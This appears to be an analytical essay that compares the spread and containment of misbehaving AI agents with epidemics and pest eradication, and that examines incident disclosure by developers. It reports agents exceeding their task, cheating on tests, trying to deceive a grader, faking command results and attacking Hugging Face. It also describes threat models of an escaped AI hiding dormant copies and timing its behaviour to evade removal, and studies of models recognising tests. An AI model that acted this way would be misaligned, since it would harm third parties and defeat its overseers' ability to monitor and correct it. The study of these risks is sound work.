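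The researchers built 20 scenarios to test how readily agents adopt an unsafe plan, covering work such as releasing software, issuing refunds and handling medical information. In each, an agent could complete the job safely or take one specific harmful action. The agent received either an ordinary task, a direct request to take the harmful action, or a work history in which another agent had accepted the harmful request, made its checks and was about to act. In the third condition, the only new instruction was "Continue". The researchers counted only the harmful actions that the agent carried out, not what it said.

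| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

In the headline result, harmful actions rose from 0–5 per cent on ordinary tasks to 40–95 per cent after exposure to another agent. That comparison exaggerates the other agent's influence, because the ordinary tasks contained no harmful request. Comparing exposure with a direct request is fairer, and gives an increase of 5 to 45 percentage points. The Qwen model carried out almost every harmful request, so little can be learned about contagion from its results. The two GLM models are more worrying because they usually refused the direct request but often finished the same job for another agent.

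A follow-up test suggests why. When the researchers cut the inherited history short, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the remaining part ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of text or reasoning. Seeing a complete action seems to have influenced the model more than seeing partial text or reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm with the shortened histories, but it stalled and never finished the job safely either, so counting only harmful actions would overstate its resistance.

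Wu and colleagues caution that they ran each scenario only once per model and condition, and that even no harmful actions in 20 ordinary tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. The inherited histories came from a Qwen model with weakened safeguards, so natural messages between agents might be more or less persuasive. Each test covered a single handover. The team also showed that agents in supposedly separate test environments could exchange information under one common default setting, but no agent found that route by itself. They did not measure contact rates or recovery times, so nobody can calculate R from their results.

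Agents can also pick up good habits from one another. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote their own standing instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried to trick each model 30 times with hidden commands. All four fell for fewer of the tricks than before. The most susceptible model fell for 33 per cent, down from 53 per cent. The forum had unusually many posts about security, which probably explains the result. The outcome could easily differ on a forum full of advice on cheating.

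*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated AI assistants whose users exchanged files. It found that 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of transmissions. COVID-19 spread in a similarly uneven way. The "infection" was an instruction that researchers had planted and refined until it spread, so the simulation does not measure how often such an instruction would arise naturally. The paper notes that, according to OpenAI, instructions that copy themselves into emails and files emerged during adversarial training of the company's models, with no effect seen outside simulations.

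### How the attack on Hugging Face spread

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the July attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the transcripts of about 1,300 agents.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant each to work alone. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the permitted method. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board on an internal service that the agents shared. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

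The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained them. Much of their later work went into deceiving this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so most of the effort was unnecessary.

Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. By the afternoon about 700 were taking part. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model not meant for release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

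Hugging Face noticed the intruders itself and cut off their access on 13 July. By then the attack had shrunk. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grading. This was only a partial success for containment, because many of the "infected" agents stopped before anybody isolated them.

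It also did not end the wider problem. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

### Contagion or common instructions

Both played a part, at different stages. Common circumstances explain much of how the agents came together. They had the same kind of task, nearly all ran on the same model, and an impossible task pushed them towards the same shared service. Another board had appeared about five hours before the main one, which suggests that setting one up was a natural step for agents in that position. Wu and colleagues also mention a public wiki where agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. A reconstruction found about 18,000 posts there by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI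 systems.

Most agents got the idea of attacking Hugging Face from the board. Their original instructions were to use one particular weakness in one program. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

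Those agents had already spent hours helping one another to cheat, which may help explain why the adoption rate looks extremely high. A newcomer with a solvable task might have reacted differently. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, according to one researcher there, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. To tell whether the behavior spread between agents or arose from common causes, investigators would need to compare agents on the same tasks with and without access to the board. Nearly all the transcripts in this investigation came from agents that had used the board.

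The board also makes the incident less like a chain of infections. Epidemiologists distinguish between outbreaks that spread from person to person and those with a common source, such as a contaminated well. Closing the well can stop an outbreak faster than tracing everyone who drank from it. The board resembled a common source because a single post could reach hundreds of agents at once. But some agents recruited others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to that coordinator.

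The exact figures are uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Agents had also deliberately faked command results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

### What is known about R, doubling time and detection delay

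Of the three quantities estimated in the table, only the detection delay has a value that was measured in a real incident and can be used with little adjustment.

| Quantity | Copying a model | Agent contagion |
|---|---|---|
| R | Unknown outside the laboratory. Open-weight Qwen models that succeeded at all made 0.06 to 0.33 copies per attempt on machines that researchers supplied | 1.3 to 2.1 for agents infected early in a simulation with a planted instruction. Unknown for agents in ordinary use |
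| Doubling time | About 2.4 hours, if a copy succeeds one time in three and never runs out of targets | Under an hour on the board's first evening, but not steady afterwards |
| Detection delay | Unknown for AI. The median for ordinary intrusions into companies is ten days | About 11 days from the board's first message to OpenAI's detection of unusual activity |

The board's doubling time is especially easy to misread. Going from one agent to more than 50 in a few hours takes between five and six doublings, but many of the later agents joined because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. An epidemiologist would count those as arrivals from outside, not as evidence that R is above 1.

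An R above 1 doesn't guarantee exponential growth. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections rose at a roughly constant rate, because an assistant could catch the instruction only when its user opened an infected file. R fell below 1 as the simulation ran out of uninfected assistants. If agent contagion usually spreads this way, ten times the capacity to respond would give responders about ten times as long, rather than the few extra doubling times it gives them against a virus. But infected files stayed dangerous, much like the seeds of Scotch broom. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run, so clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended the outbreak.

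For copied models, the most useful missing number is how many machines an agent could find and take over without help. A controlled test could estimate part of it, for instance by hiding a few suitable machines among thousands of unsuitable ones and adding ordinary defences. Without that number, laboratory success rates aren't enough to tell whether R would be above or below 1.

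## Whether the threat adapts to the response

Germs and pests can overcome a response without planning if they differ in how well they survive it and pass those differences on. People who object to the outbreak comparison often underestimate this ability. They argue that germs and pests don't plan, so a response that works against them may fail against something that does. For example, an AI agent might notice that its methods were failing and try others, whereas every copy of the Slammer worm inherited the same two programming mistakes.

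### Variants and the end of elimination

If public health measures prevent a fraction *c* of transmission, R falls to R₀ × (1 − *c*). To bring R below 1, *c* has to be greater than 1 − 1/R₀. Measures that stopped one version of a virus can therefore fail against a more contagious one, even if everyone follows them just as carefully.

New Zealand eliminated three outbreaks between March 2020 and March 2021, according to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*. *Marginal effects of public health measures and COVID-19 disease burden in China* reports that China contained hundreds of outbreaks. Then the Delta variant reached New Zealand in August 2021, and Omicron spread in China in 2022.

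The table compares the cut in transmission each version required with the cut the measures achieved. The New Zealand figures come from Binny, Lustig and colleagues (2022), *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, and Jelley, Douglas and colleagues (2022), *Genomic epidemiology of Delta SARS-CoV-2 during transition from elimination to suppression*. The Shanghai figures come from *Age-specific transmission dynamics under suppression control measures during SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 epidemic*, and the figures for China as a whole come from Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023), *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’*.

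| Outbreak | R without measures | Cut needed | R under measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strain, New Zealand, 2020 | 2.5–3 | 60–67% | Close to zero |
| Delta, New Zealand, 2021 | At least 6 | At least 83% | 0.57 at its lowest, above 1 from 11 September |
| Omicron, Shanghai, spring 2022 | 7.9 | 87% | Below 1 on 18 April |
| Omicron, China, November 2022 | 3.13 | 68% | 1.57 |

The two Omicron estimates differ so much partly because they depend on how much time researchers assume between one infection and the next.

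New Zealand locked down the whole country on the day it found its first Delta case. Within three weeks, new infections had fallen from about 73 a day to 14. But the reproduction number rose above 1 again ten days before Auckland's restrictions eased. The virus had reached unvaccinated people in emergency and transitional housing, where isolation and contact tracing were difficult or impossible. In early October the government gave up on elimination.

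Even at its lowest R, the country had little margin for error. At an R of 0.57, it takes about eight generations of infection to go from 73 new infections a day to fewer than one. The same lockdown would have cut the first strain's R to about 0.3, and the same drop would have taken four generations. Jelley and colleagues estimated R from viral genomes instead of case counts and found that it stayed near 1 even under the strictest lockdown. They also found clusters that seemed to die out and then reappeared weeks later, so the case counts had missed some chains of infection.

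Scientists first detected Delta in India, and it spread around the world because it was more transmissible and better at evading immunity. New Zealand's measures did not cause it to evolve, but a country that contains its own outbreaks is still exposed to variants that evolve elsewhere. Similarly, an escaped AI agent could become harder to contain by replacing its model with a newer open-weight one that somebody else had published.

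A change can spread through a population by chance, without being an adaptation. During New Zealand's Delta outbreak, a version of the virus with a small genetic deletion first appeared in late August and made up more than 90 per cent of sequenced cases by early October. Yet Jelley and colleagues found no evidence that it was more transmissible, and it may have spread only because of where it was when restrictions eased. Investigators who saw a new behaviour take over a population of AI agents would also have to rule out chance.

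Shanghai suppressed Omicron, but only by confining a city of about 25 million people for roughly two months. By early November 2022, with strict measures still in force across China, cases were doubling every 4.7 days. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the measures were preventing 56 per cent of transmission, too little to stop the growth. After the government dropped nearly all of them in December, the doubling time fell to 1.6 days. The policy's economic and social harm, as well as Omicron, contributed to its end.

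Ge, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of public-health measures for zeroing out different SARS-CoV-2 variants*, studied 131 outbreaks in China. They estimate that social distancing reduced R by more than half before Delta, but by only about a third against Omicron. In their simulations, contact tracing and masks could contain a virus with an R₀ below 3 within 60 days in a city of any size. If R₀ was above 8, no combination of measures that began after day 14 stopped transmission within 60 days.

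### Rodents that survive the poison

Poisoning rodents can select for immunity to the poison. Suppose one mouse in a thousand is immune to a poison that kills 99 per cent of the others. In a population of 10,000, the first poisoning leaves about 110 mice, ten of them immune. If the survivors breed back to 10,000 each time with the same proportion immune, the second poisoning leaves about 1,000, most of them immune, and the third kills fewer than one mouse in ten.

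An eradication campaign tries to avoid this by killing every animal in one operation. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* contrasts this with routine control, which leaves survivors and has to be repeated. It counts nearly 600 successful eradications of rodents from islands. *The LAST Mile* puts the success rate of island eradications at nearly 88 per cent over the past century, across all invasive mammals. Selection evidently doesn't cause most of these campaigns to fail, although those against rodents still rely heavily on poison.

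Managers can also check for resistance before they start poisoning. *Mus musculus populations in Western Australia lack VKORC1 mutations conferring resistance* found none of the resistance mutations it tested for in mice from Perth and Browse Island. It notes that earlier campaigns in the state went ahead without this check, and recommends regular tests and a temporary switch to another poison or to traps if resistance appears.

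Rats can also survive because they don't eat the bait. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* reports that a campaign on Henderson Island in the South Pacific nearly succeeded, and found no sign that the rats were resistant to the poison. A few rats may never have come across the pellets, or may have preferred the island's natural food. The same method could work next time if those rats survived by chance, but if they had inherited a dislike of the bait, their descendants would be harder to poison.

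### What planning would add

Pathogens and pests adapt to a response through selection, which requires some of them to survive it and have time to multiply. An AI that could plan might avoid even the first attempt to remove it, for instance by securing spare machines before anyone cut off the ones it was using. It could also choose when to reveal itself, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Gruetzemacher chooses a response based on this difference. An accident among AI systems stops once operators disconnect the systems from one another, so automatic circuit breakers suit it. An adversary works against the response, so authorities have to keep each measure in place until they confirm the threat is gone. He describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. An AI that understood this would try to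 get through that period unnoticed.

The AI might also leave dormant copies. Weed seeds lie dormant in the soil too, but they can't detect whether eradication crews have left. Gruetzemacher imagines a copy that has learned from the failed first attempt and restarts when it infers from the news that authorities are relaxing their measures. If the AI were still running, it could try to persuade people to help it. If it stayed quiet, people would be tempted to reconnect their networks too soon. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment would make it almost certain that the AI was gone, but doubts that anyone would do this without a near-existential disaster.

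### Signs of concealment in current models

An AI can time its behaviour in this way only if it knows when people are watching. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, measured how often models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. The share of samples in which they did so rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent during one OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In experiments with OpenAI's o3 model, such reasoning made covert rule-breaking less likely. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it has recognised the test.

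However, the models often misjudged what a test was for, and Apollo Research found no evidence that they were actively pursuing long-term misaligned goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made a similar mistake. They were able to plan, but they wrongly guessed that a check existed and put a lot of effort into deceiving it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that the run was part of o3's training. They suggest that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task, so training may keep selecting for it. In one test, this kind of reasoning fell from 54.9 per cent of samples late in the run to 2.7 per cent in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing such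 thoughts down. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about three replies in 10,000.

If Schoen and Nitishinskaya are right, selection during training can produce an AI system that reasons about its overseers, so selection and planning are less separate in AI than in biology.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contained mixed evidence in 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests but did not always say so. Its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model represented some of its actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reported that the model behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures, but also noted "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the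 card underestimates test recognition because a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, though it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Forkast reports, however, that Astra was easier to monitor than its predecessor when overseers looked only at its actions. OpenAI monitors all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, as an extra safeguard and to learn more about how the model behaves. Forkast also reports that Apollo Research found Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, a figure not directly comparable with the earlier 20.6 per cent.

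These findings suggest that models increasingly have one of the abilities that strategic hiding would require, but they don't show that any model has hidden in order to spread.

### Three cases

How a threat adapts changes what responders can expect.

| | No adaptation | Adaptation by selection | Adaptation by planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment window | Depends on the doubling time, detection and capacity | Can shrink as faster-spreading or harder-to-stop versions take over | May close before anyone detects the threat |
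| Eradication | Repeating a method that works can finish the job | Repeated partial removal can leave survivors that are harder to remove | Responders also have to find hidden copies and keep containment in place meanwhile |
| Proof of absence | Fruitless searches add up to strong evidence | Survivors may be the ones that the search tends to miss | The threat may be quiet on purpose |

Adaptation can greatly weaken proof of absence. In the earlier example of the poisoned island, the search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting any survivors, so finding none raised managers' confidence that the rats were gone from 50 to 91 per cent. But if the rats survived because they avoid bait, a search with baited traps might have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting them. Finding none would then raise confidence to just 53 per cent.

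Searches for suspicious behaviour have the same weakness against an AI that hides on purpose. Scanning storage devices for the model's weights is better, provided the file is unaltered and within reach, because a scan can find the file even when the model isn't running.

Copies of an AI model don't automatically evolve. If they have identical weights and instructions, there are few differences for selection to act on, and most random changes probably wouldn't help them. Agents could come to differ by rewriting their own instructions or retraining their models. Current agents that did so would probably fall somewhere between the second and third cases, since they can plan but, as METR found, are still poor at strategy and stealth.

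### Responders learn too

New Zealand brought Delta under control, but by then it had given up on elimination. Between 17 August and 10 November 2021, the share of eligible people with at least one vaccine dose rose from 38 to 89 per cent, and R fell below 1 without a return to the strictest lockdown. Binny and colleagues could not separate the effect of vaccination from the effect of the remaining restrictions.

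Unlike doctors and pest managers, AI developers can study an exact copy of the model they are facing. They can put it in the same situation thousands of times, change one detail and look at what happens inside it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being in a test. Some forms of misbehaviour then increased modestly, which gives a rough idea of how much recognising the test had improved the results.

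Developers can also turn an incident into a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Astra may have recognised the test. Forkast reports that Astra carried out attacks on software supply chains in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, so a perfect score on one test is limited reassurance.

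Studying a copy helps only if investigators know which model they are facing and can obtain it. Hugging Face did not know which model it was facing. An escaped agent may also have changed since it left, for example by collecting notes that the laboratory copy lacks.

Responders can rehearse as often as they like, while an escaped agent may get only one attempt. Responders lose some of that advantage if the agent can read about their methods. They could keep some tests and searches secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether those methods work.

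## Why early cases go unreported

Outsiders can't study a threat or search for it until somebody tells them it exists. The first person to see it is often a doctor, a farmer or an on-call engineer, and that person or their superiors may have good reasons to keep quiet. A containment window can close before anyone who knows about the threat tells someone who could help.

### What a report costs

A government that finds a new disease in its territory can expect vaccines and foreign experts if it reports the disease, but other countries may cancel flights and stop buying its exports. If it stays silent, it avoids those losses unless somebody else discovers the outbreak. In that case it loses more than it would have by reporting, because the disease has had time to spread and other governments no longer trust it.

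Suppose, with invented figures, that the help is worth 10, the sanctions cost 40, and being found out costs 60. Reporting then costs 40 − 10 = 30. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, silence costs 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average, and the government has no reason to prefer either. In general, reporting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > (*S* − *H*)/*L*

where *p* is the chance of discovery, *S* the cost of sanctions, *H* the value of the help and *L* the loss if somebody else reveals the outbreak. Small changes can tip the balance.

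| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Countries that report receive compensation of 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Outsiders discover 70 per cent of hidden outbreaks | 30 | 42 |
| Trading partners halve their sanctions on countries that report | 10 | 30 |
| Outsiders discover only 30 per cent of hidden outbreaks | 30 | 18 |

The last row is probably closest to the start of a real outbreak. In Pekar and colleagues' simulations of COVID-19, about 70 per cent of outbreaks died out without any intervention. If nobody ever notices the outbreaks that die out, the chance of discovery when the first patient appears is at most 30 per cent, and the government expects to lose little by staying silent. A few weeks later the outbreak is plainly growing, discovery is almost certain, and the government expects to lose nearly 60 by staying silent. It now prefers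 to report, but the containment window may have closed. Self-interest therefore favours silence early on, when a report would do the most good.

The government's comparison of 30 with 18 also leaves out the epidemic's cost to other countries, even if that cost reaches 1,000.

### Evidence that governments hold back

Richard Cash and Vasant Narasimhan (2000) examined two governments that did report outbreaks. Peru announced a cholera epidemic in 1991, and India announced an outbreak of plague in 1994. Importers turned away Peruvian seafood, and several countries suspended flights to India. Common estimates put the losses at about $770 million for Peru and $1.7 billion for India. Cash and Narasimhan concluded that developing countries often gain little from reporting and suffer large economic losses. They chose two notorious cases, so the losses are a poor guide to a typical outbreak, but a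 health minister deciding whether to report would have remembered those cases.

Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that other governments can't credibly promise to react mildly to an outbreak, because they may face strong pressure to close their borders once it is public. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel restrictions against the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO). Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO’s International Health Regulations*, argues that leaders used these restrictions to protect themselves politically at home. If so, a country can't avoid restrictions by reporting promptly and honestly, because they depend partly on voters in other countries.

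A government may report an outbreak late because it hasn't noticed the disease or because it doesn't want to report it. In 2019 Catherine Worsnop tested these explanations on data about how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that both inability and unwillingness delayed reports. More laboratories would therefore solve only part of the problem.

A change in the rules for pilgrims provides a more direct test. From 1988, citizens of countries that reported meningitis had to be vaccinated before travelling to Mecca for the Hajj. In 1996 a new scheme began to supply vaccine to countries with outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared the reports that 54 African countries sent to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. Reporting fell after the vaccination requirements came in, especially among countries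 that had earlier reported relatively few cases. After 1996, it rose among countries that had previously reported no outbreaks. In the example's terms, *S* went up in 1988 and *H* went up in 1996, and governments responded to both. But Africa also had one of its worst recorded meningitis epidemics in 1996, so some of the later increase may reflect more disease. The fall after 1988 is harder to explain that way.

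Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, treat the decision to report as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries react to what it reveals. They find that sanctions can encourage reporting if countries impose them out of fear that a silent country is hiding something. If a silent government loses 15 from such suspicion, its total loss from silence rises to 45, while its loss from reporting stays at 30. But suspicion also harms countries with nothing to hide.

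In a theoretical model, better tests may fail to increase reporting, because a report based on a reliable test is more believable and so leads to greater trade losses. News reports and rumours work better. They reach other countries whatever the government decides, so they are less likely to discourage it from reporting. This result fits the association described in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*. That association doesn't prove causation, since countries with a free press differ from others in many ways.

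One Health Trust (2011) warns that countries have a further incentive to cut back their own surveillance if donors make subsidies conditional on reporting.

### China twice, and South Africa

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) write in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* that in November 2002, officials in Guangdong province told China's health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. The ministry reported 300 cases of the disease, later named SARS, to the WHO on 11 February 2003. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 87 days before that report. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) note in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* that plans to contain a deadly influenza pandemic depend on recognising human-to-human transmission within about three weeks of the first case. SARS could still be contained after 87 days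 only because patients became most infectious after they fell ill.

Officials did eventually lose their jobs for staying silent. In April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals in Beijing were treating far more patients than the government admitted. Within two weeks the government raised the capital's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. China also suffered the economic losses it had hoped to avoid. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the outbreak.

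After that experience, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. In Wuhan, early reporting by doctors worked reasonably well. Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist, alerted her hospital on 27 December 2019, and the hospital told the district's disease control centre. The delay came at higher levels. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website, had to ask China for details, and received a reply on 3 January. That day, police made the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang sign a statement admitting to false comments, because he had warned former classmates about the disease in a private chat.

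For nearly a week in mid-January, while the province held its annual political meetings, the official case count stayed at 41. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January without permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification". The government did not confirm until 20 January that the virus spread between people. Wuhan's mayor later said on television that a local official could release such information only with authorisation. Lai and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented two-thirds of China's cases by the end of February.

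Some of the hesitation was ordinary uncertainty. With 27 known cases and no test, honest officials could have disagreed about what the cases were. But uncertainty can't explain why the police silenced a doctor, and it also gave those who preferred to wait a respectable reason to do so.

In November 2021, South African scientists noticed an unfamiliar variant of the COVID-19 virus, reported it to the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours that evening, and the United States and the European Union followed within days. The Dutch health institute soon found that the variant, by then called Omicron, had been in the Netherlands before South Africa's announcement.

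South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The complaint resembles Malani and Laxminarayan's result about better tests. A country with weaker laboratories might have had the same outbreak and continued to receive tourists for another month. South Africa reported anyway, so the simple payoffs don't fully explain whether a country reports. Its scientists worked openly with colleagues abroad, who would probably have found the variant soon even if South Africa had not reported it.

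### Paying farmers to speak up

Farmers face the same choice on a smaller scale. If a grower reports a foreign pest, officials may destroy the whole crop. Australia tries to remove this deterrent by paying growers for crops and property that crews destroy under an approved plan. These payments, called owner reimbursement costs, are meant to leave growers neither worse nor better off than if the pest had not been found on their land.

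The payments come from the standing deed under which Australian governments and industries share the cost of eradicating plant pests. It has been in place since 2005, and a similar deed for animal diseases since 2002. The plant deed sorts pests into four categories by who benefits from their removal. Governments pay the whole cost for pests that mainly threaten the public or the environment. In the other three categories, they pay 80, 50 or 20 per cent, with the share falling as growers benefit more, and the affected industries pay the rest. Because the shares are settled beforehand, nobody has to negotiate over money while the pest spreads. An industry that would have to help pay for a large eradication also has a reason to urge its members to report pests early, while the outbreak is still small.

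Growers receive these payments only if the national committee approves a response plan, which requires that eradication be feasible. This roughly rewards early reporting, since a pest reported late is more likely to have spread too far to eradicate. But a grower who reports promptly can still get nothing if the pest has already spread from someone else's farm.

Generous compensation creates moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking fewer precautions when somebody else will pay for the damage. Suppose a herd is worth $1 million, and spending $20,000 on fences and disinfectant cuts the yearly chance of infection from 10 to 5 per cent. Without compensation, the farmer avoids an average of $50,000 a year in losses, so he buys them. If the government pays the full value of any herd it culls, he saves nothing by buying them, so he doesn't.

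Paying farmers too little encourages them to hide the disease. If the same farmer could sell the infected animals quietly for $400,000, the government would have to offer more than 40 per cent of their value to get a report. It would also have to offer less than 60 per cent to keep the fences worth buying. Any rate between those limits would achieve both aims, but if fences cost $35,000, the upper limit would fall to 30 per cent and no rate would work. The government would then need another measure, such as a fine for hiding the disease or a rule that only farms with proper fences qualify for payment.

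When officials cull birds to control bird flu, Britain pays farmers only for the healthy ones. A farmer who reports the first sick birds therefore receives more than one who waits, because more of the flock is still healthy. Until 2022, the payment was based on the number of birds still healthy when the cull ended, by which time many had often died. Britain now counts the healthy birds at the start of planned culling.

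Fines alone have worked poorly when outsiders rarely discover what farmers hide. In 2002 a British court convicted the pig farmer Bobby Waugh of failing to report foot-and-mouth disease on his farm, which investigators identified as the probable source of the 2001 epidemic. Authorities had slaughtered more than six million animals before he was convicted.

### When AI companies disclosed

AI developers can usually see what their agents do long before anyone else can connect it to them. The table shows when the parties learned of four incidents that became public in 2026.

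| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | Those affected learned from the developer | Public knew | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20–21 July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian government |
| German website | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Reuters |
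| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what happened next, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had broken into its own systems, and a day later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

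Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* measures the delay from the intrusion to OpenAI's confirmation. For most of that time, OpenAI seems not to have known that its models were responsible. Its earlier choices are harder to excuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, according to Willison's timeline, the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI then deleted their messages and reported a software flaw to the vendor. The public learned of none of this before the attack. Outside investigators could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner because,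 as Mission Local reports, they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it handled the incident.

In the Medicare case, the delay after the company knew was much longer. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a government portal and retrieved public and non-public statistics. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates this to 18 July, but government documents place it a month earlier. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It notified the agency responsible for the portal 29 days later, through an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency read the message until the following afternoon.

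OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*). Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have warned the agency on the first day and sent the details later. The portal remained vulnerable until officials took it offline on 15 September.

Information then also moved slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail arrived, and the public heard after two weeks. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia, the agency that ran the portal, had taken 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 out of 165 data breaches.

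Anthropic disclosed its incidents before anyone else made them public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when journalists and officials were already asking what other companies had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also disclosed hacks by its models in those weeks. One company's exposure may have raised its rivals' estimates of *p*.

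Four incidents are too few to estimate a rate, and the sample is biased because the table can't include incidents that a developer kept quiet and no outsider noticed. The Medicare breach might have been missing too if OpenAI had kept quiet, since Australian agencies had not detected it before the company's e-mail. OpenAI's decision to report it counts in the company's favour, and suggests that conscience or concern for reputation can outweigh a low chance of discovery, at least while the whole industry is under scrutiny.

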